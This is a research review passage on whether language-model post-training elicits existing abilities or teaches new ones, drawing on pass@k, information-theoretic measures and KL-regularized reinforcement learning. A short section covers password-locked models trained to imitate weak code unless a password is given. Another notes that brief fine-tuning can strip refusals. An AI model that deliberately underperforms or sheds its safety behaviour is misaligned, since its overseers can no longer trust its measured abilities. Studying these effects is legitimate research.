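This finding can distinguish superficial alignment from elicitation. The strong form of superficial alignment predicts that tuning changes only words of style and format, while elicitation allows it to change any token, including the one that commits the model to a better method of solving a problem. If every shifted token really were stylistic, that would favor superficial alignment.

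But the count of shifted tokens understates how much tuning does. At every position, the base model is given what the tuned model has written so far, so after "Thank you for asking! The" it needs little further steering. If 7% of tokens are shifted, a 200-token answer contains 14 places where the base model would probably have chosen a different token, and the two answers might have had little in common after the first. The count is also based on ranks, so a token whose probability rises from 40% to 99% counts as unshifted if it was already the most likely.

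One token can also matter more than all the others, because it can decide whether the answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* gives the example of a bakery bill that comes to $694. Llama 2 Chat added it up correctly, but at one digit of the working, where the chat model wrote a 6, the base model gave the highest probability to an 8.

Lin and colleagues group refusals and safety warnings, including words like "cannot", with stylistic tokens. This is also open to dispute, because a refusal decides whether the user gets help. On the persona-selection account, the Assistant's character should show especially in refusals. Lin and colleagues' list of shifted words therefore supports superficial alignment over elicitation of abilities, but not over persona selection.

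*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* isolated the superficial part of alignment by retraining only the base model's output layer, which turns its final internal state into token probabilities, to imitate the chat model. This does change some weights, but it makes clearer which effects of tuning are superficial. Retraining recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, 78% of that in truthfulness and 58% of that in mathematics. It removed nearly all the difference between the models in the first ten or so tokens, but less of the difference later on. Superficial alignment therefore describes refusals and the openings of responses well, but mathematical ability less well.

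### Matching the content of an answer

URIAL's prompt is the same for every request, so it can supply a style but few of the facts that an answer needs. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) tested whether a base model could also reproduce what a particular tuned model would say, using 434 short questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests from LIMA's data. They compared Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 Chat, and Mistral 7B with its tuned version.

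To measure similarity, the researchers reduced each answer to its set of word stems, leaving out common words such as "the". They then divided the number of stems the two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. Two answers with 100 stems each, 50 of them shared, get 50/150, or 0.33. For each question, the researchers drew five answers from the prompted base model and kept the highest similarity to one of the chat model's answers. For comparison, they measured how similar the chat model's answers to the same question were to each other.

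The base model came closest to matching the chat model when its prompt contained three example answers by the chat model and a short hint about what the new answer should say. Its best answers then scored 0.33 on the open-ended requests, compared with 0.34 when the chat model's answers were scored against each other. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning captures the useful part of what the base model can already do, without extending it.

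The comparison favors the base model because it sets the best of that model's five samples against an average. Averaging the base model's samples as well lowers the 0.31 on disputed questions to 0.25.

The hints are a more serious problem. Each was GPT-4's summary of the chat model's own answer to the same question, so it could supply information that the base model lacked or wouldn't have included. Lake and colleagues' results without hints partly address this. On the disputed questions, Llama 2 7B scored 0.11 with no help and 0.27 with the chat model's answers to three similar questions but no hint, so the examples alone account for about four fifths of the rise to 0.31. The hints also didn't make the answers more helpful. GPT-4 rated helpfulness at 4.41 out of 5 with the similar questions, 4.38 with the hints and 4.78 for the chat model.

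Hints written from the base model's own samples would answer the objection better, since they could contain only what the base model had already produced. Another approach is to account for the information in the prompt by measuring its length in bits, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues do.

### Sampling many times

A base model may be able to solve a problem but do so only rarely, whatever the prompt. To check, researchers draw k answers and count the problem as solved if at least one is correct. The share of problems solved this way is the model's pass@k. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving a problem within k tries is

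pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the model has about a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once. A tuned model that solves it half the time is fifty times as likely to succeed on a single try, but with 500 tries each, both models have a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once. The new-learning explanation predicts that the base model will still fail to solve some problems even with many tries.

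The test requires answers that a program can mark right or wrong, so the main results come from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They may not hold for training on human preferences.

Yue, Chen and colleagues ran the test on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models from 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). For mathematics, the reinforcement learning started directly from the base models. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

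Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in AIME, a US math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guesser has a 64% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and, leaving out one unclear case, for five of six AIME problems. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass the tests by guessing, though the programming models had already had some post-training before the reinforcement learning.

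The test can detect new abilities. Yue and colleagues also tried a 7B model that had learned to imitate worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k stayed well above its base model's at every k tested. The chosen responses in Olmo 3's preference pairs for reasoning also come from a stronger model, so training on such pairs might add abilities that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts doesn't.

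### Evidence that training reaches new problems

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. The researchers took the problems that a base model failed in all 256 tries and retested them during reinforcement learning. A "non-trivial fraction" became solvable, both among problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. As training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains.

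The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Sampling the same base model again would therefore solve some of the "unsolvable" problems. A second experiment avoids this difficulty, so it gives better evidence that training expands the set of problems the model can solve. It restricted the training updates to problems on which all eight attempts had failed. On the difficult benchmarks, pass@256 over the whole benchmark rose above the base model's.

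*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that the losses occur because the model can settle on a wrong approach before it ever produces a right answer to reinforce. The problems at risk are those that the base model solves only occasionally. If it solves a problem 1% of the time and training draws eight answers, as in Yue and colleagues' own runs, there is only an 8% chance that any of them is correct. On this explanation, a fall in pass@k reflects a fault in current training methods and doesn't show that reinforcement learning can never teach anything new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum (a planned order of training problems) can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

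*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that training makes existing skills more reliable and that this lets the model reach solutions it couldn't reach before. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete all 40 about once in 7,500 tries, so 256 samples will nearly always fail to include a success. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds about one time in eight. It has learned no new kind of step, but it now solves a problem it almost never solved before. This result counts as elicitation if "ability" refers to the steps and as new learning if it refers to the whole problem, so supporters of the two views would have to agree on a definition beforehand.

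### What success and failure support

Recovering the tuned behaviour with a prompt or repeated sampling counts against the strong form of new learning but fits the other four accounts. Failing to recover it supports new learning only to the extent that one trusts the prompt and the number of samples to be adequate. URIAL's poor mathematics on Llama 2 7B could mean that the base model lacks the ability, or that it needs more than one try. The missing comparison is between a checkpoint from just before preference fine-tuning and one from just after it. Llama 2 Chat was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and human feedback, so its results don't show which of the two a prompt is replacing.

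### Assistant transcripts in the pretraining data

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have posted many chatbot conversations online, and developers such as the Allen Institute for AI have deliberately included instruction data in midtraining. A recent base model may behave like an assistant when prompted because it has learned from the output of tuned models. In that case, tuning created the behaviour in an earlier model, and the prompt only brings out what the base model learned from that model's output.

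Askell and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that prompting can work on a base model that hasn't seen ChatGPT transcripts. Their models predate ChatGPT and still became more helpful and less harmful when prompted. The experiment didn't test everything that later assistants do, or compare the prompted models directly with a later assistant. Lin and colleagues state that their base models had no tuning on instructions or preferences, but the web pages used to train those models may still have included transcripts. Models trained only on text from before ChatGPT would avoid this problem.

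The prompts themselves can bring in the same influence. URIAL's instructions come from a tuned model's system prompt, and Lin and colleagues modelled the layout of its answers on those of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they note people tend to prefer. The base model could write this way once shown how, but developers had already learned what people prefer partly by collecting their judgements and training on them. Askell and colleagues wrote their own prompt before such assistants were in wide use, so it is less open to this objection.

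## How much data or information does tuning need?

If tuning mainly brings out what a base model already has, a small amount of data should produce much of the improvement. To test this, researchers tune copies of the same base model on 100 examples, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, and plot the score against the amount of data. The explanations predict differently shaped curves.

### Three possible curves

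Suppose a base model scores 10% on a set of mathematics problems with one try each, and solves 60% of them at least once in 100 tries. On another 15%, its first answer is correct but the grading program misses it because of its format. On the strong form of superficial alignment, tuning fixes the format within 1,000 examples or so, and the score then stays at 25%. On the elicitation account, the score can rise further, quickly or slowly, until it nears 60%. On the new-learning account, the score passes 60% and keeps rising with more data.

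Superficial alignment and elicitation therefore both allow an early plateau, but they predict different heights for it. Persona selection and conditioning over speakers make more precise predictions about traits than about problem solving. Under both, each example should shift the log-odds of a trait by a measurable amount.

The amount of data is hard to measure by counting examples, because an example can be a single word or a solution thousands of tokens long. Training on more examples also usually means more training steps, so improvement can reflect longer training as well as more data.

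### Scores that keep rising

The early evidence for a plateau came from Zhou and colleagues' LIMA model. Their main comparison used a single training set of 1,000 examples, so it shows that this many can be enough for good chat answers, but not where other scores would stop rising.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* drew the curves. The researchers took base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy kept rising with more data on all four, though less smoothly for instruction following. The results fit a power law:

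score ∝ D^(1/b)

D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 4, the factor would be 1.78, so a model scoring 20% with 100 examples would score 36% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. At 100,000 the formula would give an impossible 112%, so the gains must fall below the power law at some point. We therefore can't tell how far the gains would go from a power law that holds over the tested range.

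In the same study, Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, after training on the 1,000 LIMA examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 GSM8K examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer on 84.4% of the problems and the GSM8K-trained model's on 0.24%. The judge apparently preferred chatty explanations even when the answer was wrong. A curve based on such judgements could level off early while the model was still bad at mathematics. The judge's preferences did agree with accuracy on the multi-step questions.

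To see what the extra examples improved, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. They compared the base model with models trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. Superficial alignment thus seems to explain the improvement in format but not the rest of the gain.

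This doesn't yet show new learning. A model that gets more problems right on one try may only be doing reliably what its base model did occasionally, as Yue and colleagues found with reinforcement learning. To count against elicitation, the study's curves would need to rise above the base model's pass@k. The study also found that the better base model stayed ahead at every amount of data. Elicitation predicts this, but so does new learning if a better pretrained network also learns faster.

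A further experiment shows how easily a model can seem to have learned new facts when it hasn't. The researchers wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. The base model answered 8 of 100 direct questions correctly. Fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained no news from that period raised this to 32. The fine-tuning couldn't have taught the model the events, so it must have made the model better at guessing or at using what it already knew.

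### Measuring tuning in bits

Counting bits solves the problem that examples differ in length. It also puts prompts, training data and changed weights on the same scale. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do this with a measure they call task complexity, which they build up in steps:

1. A task consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule that scores each output. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems and a correct answer scores 1.
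2. A program's score on the task is its average score over inputs drawn from the distribution.
3. The complexity of the task at score δ, written C(T_δ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ.
4. The complexity given a model, C(T_δ | θ), is the same quantity when the program can use the model's weights θ for free.

The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task at that score. If the shortest program that solves 70% of the problems were a billion bits long without access to the model and 5,000 bits long with it, the model would contain nearly a billion bits of information about the task.

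A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if some program of at most b bits brings it to score δ. In these terms, the superficial-alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are very complex on their own, but a pretrained model can reach a high score on them with a short program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to decide what counts as a short program or a high score, so they measured how the score rises with program length.

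No procedure can compute the shortest program in general. They therefore built real programs in Python, which gives an upper limit on the true complexity. The script counts towards the length, but standard software libraries and the pretrained weights are free. They built the programs in three ways:

- **Prompting** stores a few examples, sometimes with instructions as in URIAL, and puts them before each request.
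- **Training on a subset** stores some training examples, fine-tunes the model on them when the program runs, and then answers the test questions.
- **Storing an adapter** saves a small set of extra weights, trained beforehand on the full dataset, and adds them to the model.

Programs that store text compress it using the model's own predictions. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is the pretraining loss in different units. A token with probability one half takes 1 bit, and one with probability one in a thousand takes about 10. Examples that resemble what the model would write therefore take few bits to store. An ordinary adapter takes 16 bits for each number in it.

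### How far a short program goes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on GSM8K, on translation from English to French, and on IFEval's precise instructions. For most experiments they used the last checkpoint of the first training stage, which comes before midtraining, so the instruction data that developers add in midtraining can't explain those results.

With no examples in the prompt, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The script takes 3,704 bits for the prompting method and 2,832 for training on a subset, so the program's stored text is at most about 1,500 bits, or under 200 bytes. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

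Two hundred bytes seem too few to teach a network to reason about word problems, so the strong form of new learning is unlikely to explain most of this gain. The result is less useful for choosing between superficial alignment and elicitation, because those bytes could raise the score either by showing the model where to put its answer or by prompting it to work through the problem in steps. Grading the base model's answers regardless of format would help separate these two explanations.

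After that, further gains took much longer programs. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of an ordinary photograph in a research dataset. That is roughly 275 times the length for another 6.2 points, and even the largest programs did not improve on it substantially. Prompting gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training on a subset at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest.

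### Replies to two critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues can use the curve to answer *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* without disputing its data. Their definition includes the target score, so a model can need very little information to reach 72% and much more to reach 90%. Scores that keep rising after 1,000 examples are compatible with this. This reply works, but only for the weak form of superficial alignment.

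Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried the output-layer retraining that Chen and colleagues (2025) used to define superficial knowledge in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. On Olmo 3 7B, it gave neither short programs nor high scores on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a change to the last layer can reach it. This is a good objection to the definition, but it doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' narrower finding that tuning changed more than the output layer could reproduce.

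The compressed size of the training data is a better upper limit on what tuning added than the compressed size of the weight change, because anyone with the base model, the data and the training code can recreate the tuned weights. Earlier researchers compressed the difference between a base and a tuned model to about 1 bit per weight and took this as a sign that tuning adds little. This argument for superficiality is misleading because 1 bit per weight would still be about 3 billion bits for SmolLM3, whereas the whole GSM8K training set compresses to about 30 million.

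### What changes after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues next compared checkpoints with random weights, checkpoints after pretraining, and checkpoints after all of post-training. The best program for Olmo 3 7B with random weights solved 1.1% of GSM8K, against 67.6% for the pretrained model. On IFEval the figures were 26.6% and 68.5%. The model with random weights probably reaches 26.6% because even nonsense text can satisfy some of the instructions, such as avoiding commas.

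The pretrained models needed long programs to reach their best scores. Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. SmolLM3 stopped improving on GSM8K only at 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, which is about the size of the whole model. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this drop in program length as post-training bringing out what the model learned in pretraining.

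The collapse alone is weak evidence for that reading, because any successful training would produce it. If developers trained a random network until it played chess superbly, the program needed to get good chess out of it would also become very short. The information would then be in the weights, whether or not it was new to the network.

The rise in the best scores is more informative. On GSM8K, SmolLM3 went from 58.4% with the best program for the pretrained checkpoint to 82.8% after post-training, and on IFEval from 49.6% to 70.5%. Pure elicitation would have led one to expect that full fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples would already have reached the higher scores. New learning could explain the difference, but two features of the comparison make this uncertain:

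- The developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that this could partly explain the effect, and they added two other tasks to help separate it out.
- The pretrained checkpoint appears to be the one from before midtraining, which they count as a separate stage. In that case the comparison also includes midtraining, which did a lot for Olmo 3 7B's mathematics.

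In all these results, the length of the program found proves how much information is enough but not how much is necessary, since a shorter program may exist. Measuring task complexity can therefore refute new learning more easily than it can confirm it.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

Two models can have the same scores before and after training even though one had the ability all along and the other had to learn it. To distinguish such cases, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a different measure, based on how many bits of surprise the model encounters during training.

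The procedure is to show the model each training example once, record the loss on its answer in bits, and update the model before showing it the next. The sum of these losses is the cost of sending the answers to someone who has the same starting model and updates it in the same way. For n examples,

excess description length = sum of these losses − n × test loss of the final model

The subtracted term is the code length of the same number of fresh answers under the trained model. The difference is the predictive information the model learned from the data.

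Suppose an untrained model has a loss of 1 bit on each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the final model has a loss of 0.1 bits on each, or 100 bits in total. If the loss stays at 1 bit for the first ten examples and then drops to 0.1, the losses during training add up to 109 bits, which is 9 more than the final model's total. If the loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, they add up to about 550 bits, which is 450 more. The model that learns slowly therefore absorbs fifty times as much information, although both start and end at the same loss.

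Donoway and colleagues work through several idealised cases that help in reading real curves:

- **Random answers.** If the answers follow no pattern, the model can memorise them but gets no better on new ones. The measure is zero, however long the training.
- **Choosing a rule.** Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example can show which kind of reply is wanted and so improve every later answer. This is how a few examples could elicit a broad ability.
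- **Many separate pieces.** If a skill requires 100 concepts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all. The information absorbed per example rises until the model has met nearly all of them. This rise is a sign of teaching.
- **Format first.** When a task requires both a format and an ability, the information per example can start high and fall as the model learns the format, and then rise again as it acquires the ability.

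The last case resembles the finding that formatting errors level off at about 100 examples while reasoning improves for longer. To study ability, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens, so that the format doesn't hide the slower change in ability. Their examples are deliberately simplified. The measure also depends on the training method as well as the model. A different learning rate gives a different number of bits, so comparisons make sense only when the training procedure is the same.

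*Bits That Count* reports the predicted difference across several model families and tasks, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough for a model to reach much of its best performance. Controlled experiments linked this difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Without that control, a researcher could simply call fast learning "elicitation" and slow learning "teaching".

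*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) provides another control, using an ability known to be present. The researchers trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password. In one case, they taught DeepSeek 7B to imitate the poor code of a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations restored most of its coding ability, as did reinforcement learning. Elicitation should produce a curve like this, but a slower curve would not rule elicitation out, because an ability that developers hid by fine-tuning may be easier to recover than one that pretraining left scattered or half-formed.

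Elicitation can also require changing very few weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, about as much as the text in the short program for Olmo 3 32B.

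The clearest candidate for teaching is still the 2025 result of Donoway and colleagues, in which small models seemed to learn chess puzzles from scratch. A larger model may have learned enough chess in pretraining for the same puzzles to elicit the skill rather than teach it.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that fine-tuning on only 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting held-out solutions. So whether a dataset elicits abilities or teaches them depends on the model as well as the task, and one explanation may hold for large models but not small ones. The Qwen models had already gone through post-training, so the result doesn't show what the 29 solutions would do to a base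 model.

### How little it takes to undo tuning

If tuning changes little, a small amount of further training should be able to reverse it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) makes this idea precise. Developers align a starting model on a large dataset, then train the result on a much smaller one. The paper calls this process inverse alignment if it brings the model back to within a chosen distance of where it started, and calls a model elastic if a simple procedure and a much smaller dataset are enough to do this. It measures distance by how well the models compress chosen datasets, which depends on the probabilities they give to the text.

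Experiments can also measure how much data it takes to undo preference fine-tuning. Elicitation and superficial alignment both predict that it takes little, because the base model's other ways of responding are still there. Persona selection likewise predicts that it takes little data to bring back the base model's other characters. The strong form of new learning gives less reason to expect that a little data would restore all of the base model's behaviour.

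But a model can quickly lose one behaviour without returning to the base model. A model that stops refusing dangerous requests after brief training may still answer questions politely, in the assistant's format and with its skill at mathematics. The distance in the definition therefore has to cover many kinds of text, not just refusals. Damaging a behaviour can also be easier than building it. The password-locked models performed badly after training, even though their ability was intact.

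Comparing dataset sizes can also mislead. Suppose developers align a model on 100,000 examples, although 200 would have had nearly the same effect, and another 200 undo the alignment. The second dataset is 500 times smaller than the first, but tuning and reversal needed about the same amount of data. A fair test would compare the smallest dataset that produces the behaviour with the smallest one that removes it, ideally measured in bits.

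### A curve for the preference stage

None of these curves isolates preference fine-tuning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* used supervised fine-tuning, as did the experiment with 29 worked solutions. The password-locked models learned from demonstrations or from reinforcement learning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' checkpoints combine the effects of every post-training stage. The closest result comes from Ettinger and colleagues, who found that Olmo 3's scores on different tasks peaked at different amounts of preference data and then declined. That pattern fits none of the three predictions well, and most of the preference pairs were not based on human judgements.

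Existing checkpoints could provide a first answer. DPO raised Olmo 3 Instruct's score on competition mathematics from 65.1 to 79.6. Researchers could look for the shortest program that brings the supervised checkpoint to 79.6 without DPO. If a few thousand bits were enough, the preference stage would have elicited an ability that was easy to reach from the supervised checkpoint. If even very long programs failed to reach that score, it would become more likely that the model learned something new during DPO, though researchers might still find a better program.

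A full experiment would vary the amount of preference data:

1. Start from one supervised checkpoint. Have it write two responses to each of 30,000 prompts, some of them mathematics problems, and ask people which response is better.
2. Run DPO on 100 of these pairs, then on 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and all 30,000, with each set containing the smaller ones. Choose the learning rate and number of training steps separately for each size, using held-out pairs, and repeat every run with several random seeds.
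3. Measure refusals, accuracy in mathematics, and people's preferences between responses that an editor has put into the same style.
4. Compare the mathematics scores with the supervised checkpoint's own pass@k, with k fixed in advance.

The information is easy to count when the model writes both responses, because anyone with the checkpoint and the random seed can regenerate the text, so only the human choices are new. At the start of DPO, the tuned and starting models are identical, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives each response a 50% chance of being chosen, and the first choice takes exactly 1 bit to encode. Human choices are noisy, so even the final model could not predict them all. If it predicted 72% of them correctly and gave each prediction a 72% probability, each choice would still take 0.86 bits on average. Training on 10,000 pairs could then add at most about 1,450 bits of general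 information about what people prefer.

If the strong form of superficial alignment is correct, the preference for the tuned model should mostly disappear once the responses have the same style. In mathematics, a tuned model's score above the supervised checkpoint's pass@k indicates new learning rather than elicitation.

The experiment should include a run with shuffled choices, from which the model should learn nothing general. Another run could replace the chosen responses with those of a stronger model, as in Olmo 3's data, and count the bits in their text too. If the model's mathematics improved past the ceiling only in that run, the new ability probably came from the stronger model's solutions rather than from human preferences.

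## Is the tuned model the base model reweighted by evidence?

The Bayesian-conditioning account can make numerical predictions. If tuning updates a model by Bayes' rule, an experimenter can calculate the tuned model's probabilities from the starting model's probabilities and the rewards, then compare them with those of a real tuned model. This works for responses to training prompts. Predictions about the speaker behind the responses need further assumptions, but they also give a curve that an experiment could check.

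### Deriving the optimum

For a given prompt, write p₀(y) for the starting model's probability of response y, and r(y) for the reward of that response. The penalised objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, is highest when the tuned model's probabilities are

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, p₀ is the prior and p* is the posterior. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that p* is the optimum:

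1. Take any candidate model q. KL(q, p*) is the average of log q(y) − log p*(y) over responses that q generates.
2. By definition, log p*(y) = log p₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substituting this gives KL(q, p*) = KL(q, p₀) − expected reward/β + log Z.
3. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives: expected reward − β × KL(q, p₀) = β log Z − β × KL(q, p*).
4. The left side is the objective. On the right, β log Z is the same for every q, and a KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when q equals p*.

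Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with starting probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, the exponentials of reward divided by β are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing by the sum, 1.98, gives tuned probabilities of about 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. With β at 0.5, the tuned probabilities are about 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71. With β at 0.1, the third response gets more than 99.9%.

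The proof shows that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to matching a fixed target. Korbak and colleagues point out that tuning can therefore fail because the target misrepresents what people want or because training does not get close to the target.

A good fit to the formula can also be meaningless, because a researcher can use the algebra behind DPO to work backwards from any tuned model to rewards that make it fit perfectly. The account can fail a test only if the researcher knows the rewards independently of the tuned model.

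### What exact reweighting implies

Dividing p*(A) by p*(B) cancels Z:

odds of A over B after tuning = odds before × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If two responses have the same reward, their relative odds stay the same at any β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) applies this to rare good answers. If the starting model gives one correct proof 99 times as often as another, the optimal tuned model does too, even if the penalty is weakened. But small differences in reward can change the odds greatly. With β at 0.001, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

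Reweighting can't raise the probability of a response that starts at zero. Language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, so in practice this limit is a matter of degree. For a response to go from one in a trillion to 50%, its reward would have to exceed that of the alternatives by about 27.6β. The response would also have to appear during training, which is very unlikely if the model learns only from its own samples. If such a response became common without a reward advantage of that size, reweighting couldn't explain it.

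Dymetman works out the case where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Tuning then raises the log-odds of a right answer by exactly 1/β. A model that starts at 10% needs β = 0.23 to be right 90% of the time, and one that starts at 50% needs β = 0.45. The same β can therefore produce very different improvements in different starting models.

### A test of equal-reward odds

Researchers could test the prediction about equal rewards as follows:

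1. Take an open supervised checkpoint and a published reward model. Have the checkpoint write 500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and score them all.
2. For each prompt, choose pairs of responses whose rewards differ by less than 0.01β, so that the formula allows their odds to change by only about 1%. Also choose pairs whose rewards differ by β and by 2β.
3. Run reinforcement learning on the same prompts with a KL penalty towards the checkpoint until the objective stops rising. Repeat with several values of β and several random seeds.
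4. Calculate the probability that the checkpoint and each tuned model give to every response in the pairs. This takes no further sampling, because a language model can assign a probability to any text.

If tuning exactly reweights the base model, a graph of the change in log-odds against the reward difference divided by β will be a straight line through the origin with a slope of 1. A straight line with a lower slope would suggest that training moved the model toward exact reweighting but didn't reach it. Scattered points would mean that something other than the reward was changing the probabilities.

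The average change for equal-reward pairs would be close to zero even if the account were badly wrong, because the choice of which response to call A is arbitrary. Researchers should therefore measure the spread of the changes and order the responses within each pair by some feature. If the more polite response tends to gain probability relative to the other when rewards are equal, the model may have updated on who is speaking and not just on which responses score well. If the response the base model already favored tends to gain, training is narrowing the model's range beyond what the reward explains.

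Small changes in token probabilities compound over a long response. Raising each token's probability by 1% makes a 300-token response about 20 times more probable. A control run should give every response the same reward, so that any change in the odds comes from the training process itself. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, give evidence of such changes, citing a finding by Park and colleagues that a common method of limiting the size of updates can reduce variety even when the rewards are random.

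### Predicted and measured changes

Song and Zhu's own experiment comes close to this design. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, which had already been post-trained, on two small tasks. In one, the model chose which of eight safety tests to run next. In the other, it moved between twelve checkpoints in a physics problem about heat conduction. They assigned a reward to each choice but didn't show the model the rewards. With so few options, they could estimate each probability from 4,096 samples and compare it with the formula's value.

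The predicted changes in probability correlated with the measured ones at 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics problem. This supports the formula, but any successful training would make high-reward choices more common and so produce some correlation. A stricter test would compare the formula's predictions with those of a cruder rule, such as shifting a fixed share of probability to the best option.

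Training also stopped short of the optimum. Song and Zhu trained in eight rounds, each starting from the result of the last. If every round had reached its optimum, the result would have matched a single run with β at 0.047. The measured distributions corresponded to a β about three times as large. Song and Zhu attribute the gap to the limited number of training steps. The gap nearly disappeared in runs with a much stronger penalty, where each round's optimum was closer to its starting point. They fitted one correction factor per task to the measured data, so the formula predicted the pattern of changes but not their overall size.

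The model's responses in these tasks are short codes, and Song and Zhu assume, without testing it, that different ways of expressing the same choice keep their relative odds. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds in ordinary text. The researchers also made up simple numerical rewards instead of using a model of human preferences.

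Song and Zhu also gave the physics problem to the models trained on safety tests, and the probabilities hardly changed. This fits reweighting over responses, which gives no reason to expect transfer. It isn't strong evidence against conditioning on speakers, though, because the order in which someone runs safety tests reveals little about their character.

### Why training may miss the target

Dymetman distinguishes two gaps between the formula and a real model. The network may be unable to represent the target distribution, and the training procedure may fail to find the best distribution the network can represent.

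He illustrates the first gap with a tiny model that writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence earns a reward if its last token matches its first. The starting model produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. With a very weak penalty, the ideal result is the starting model restricted to the nine valid sequences, with their relative odds unchanged. But the tuned model can only look back one token, so it has no access to the first token when it writes the third. It can still score well by repeating the same token three times.

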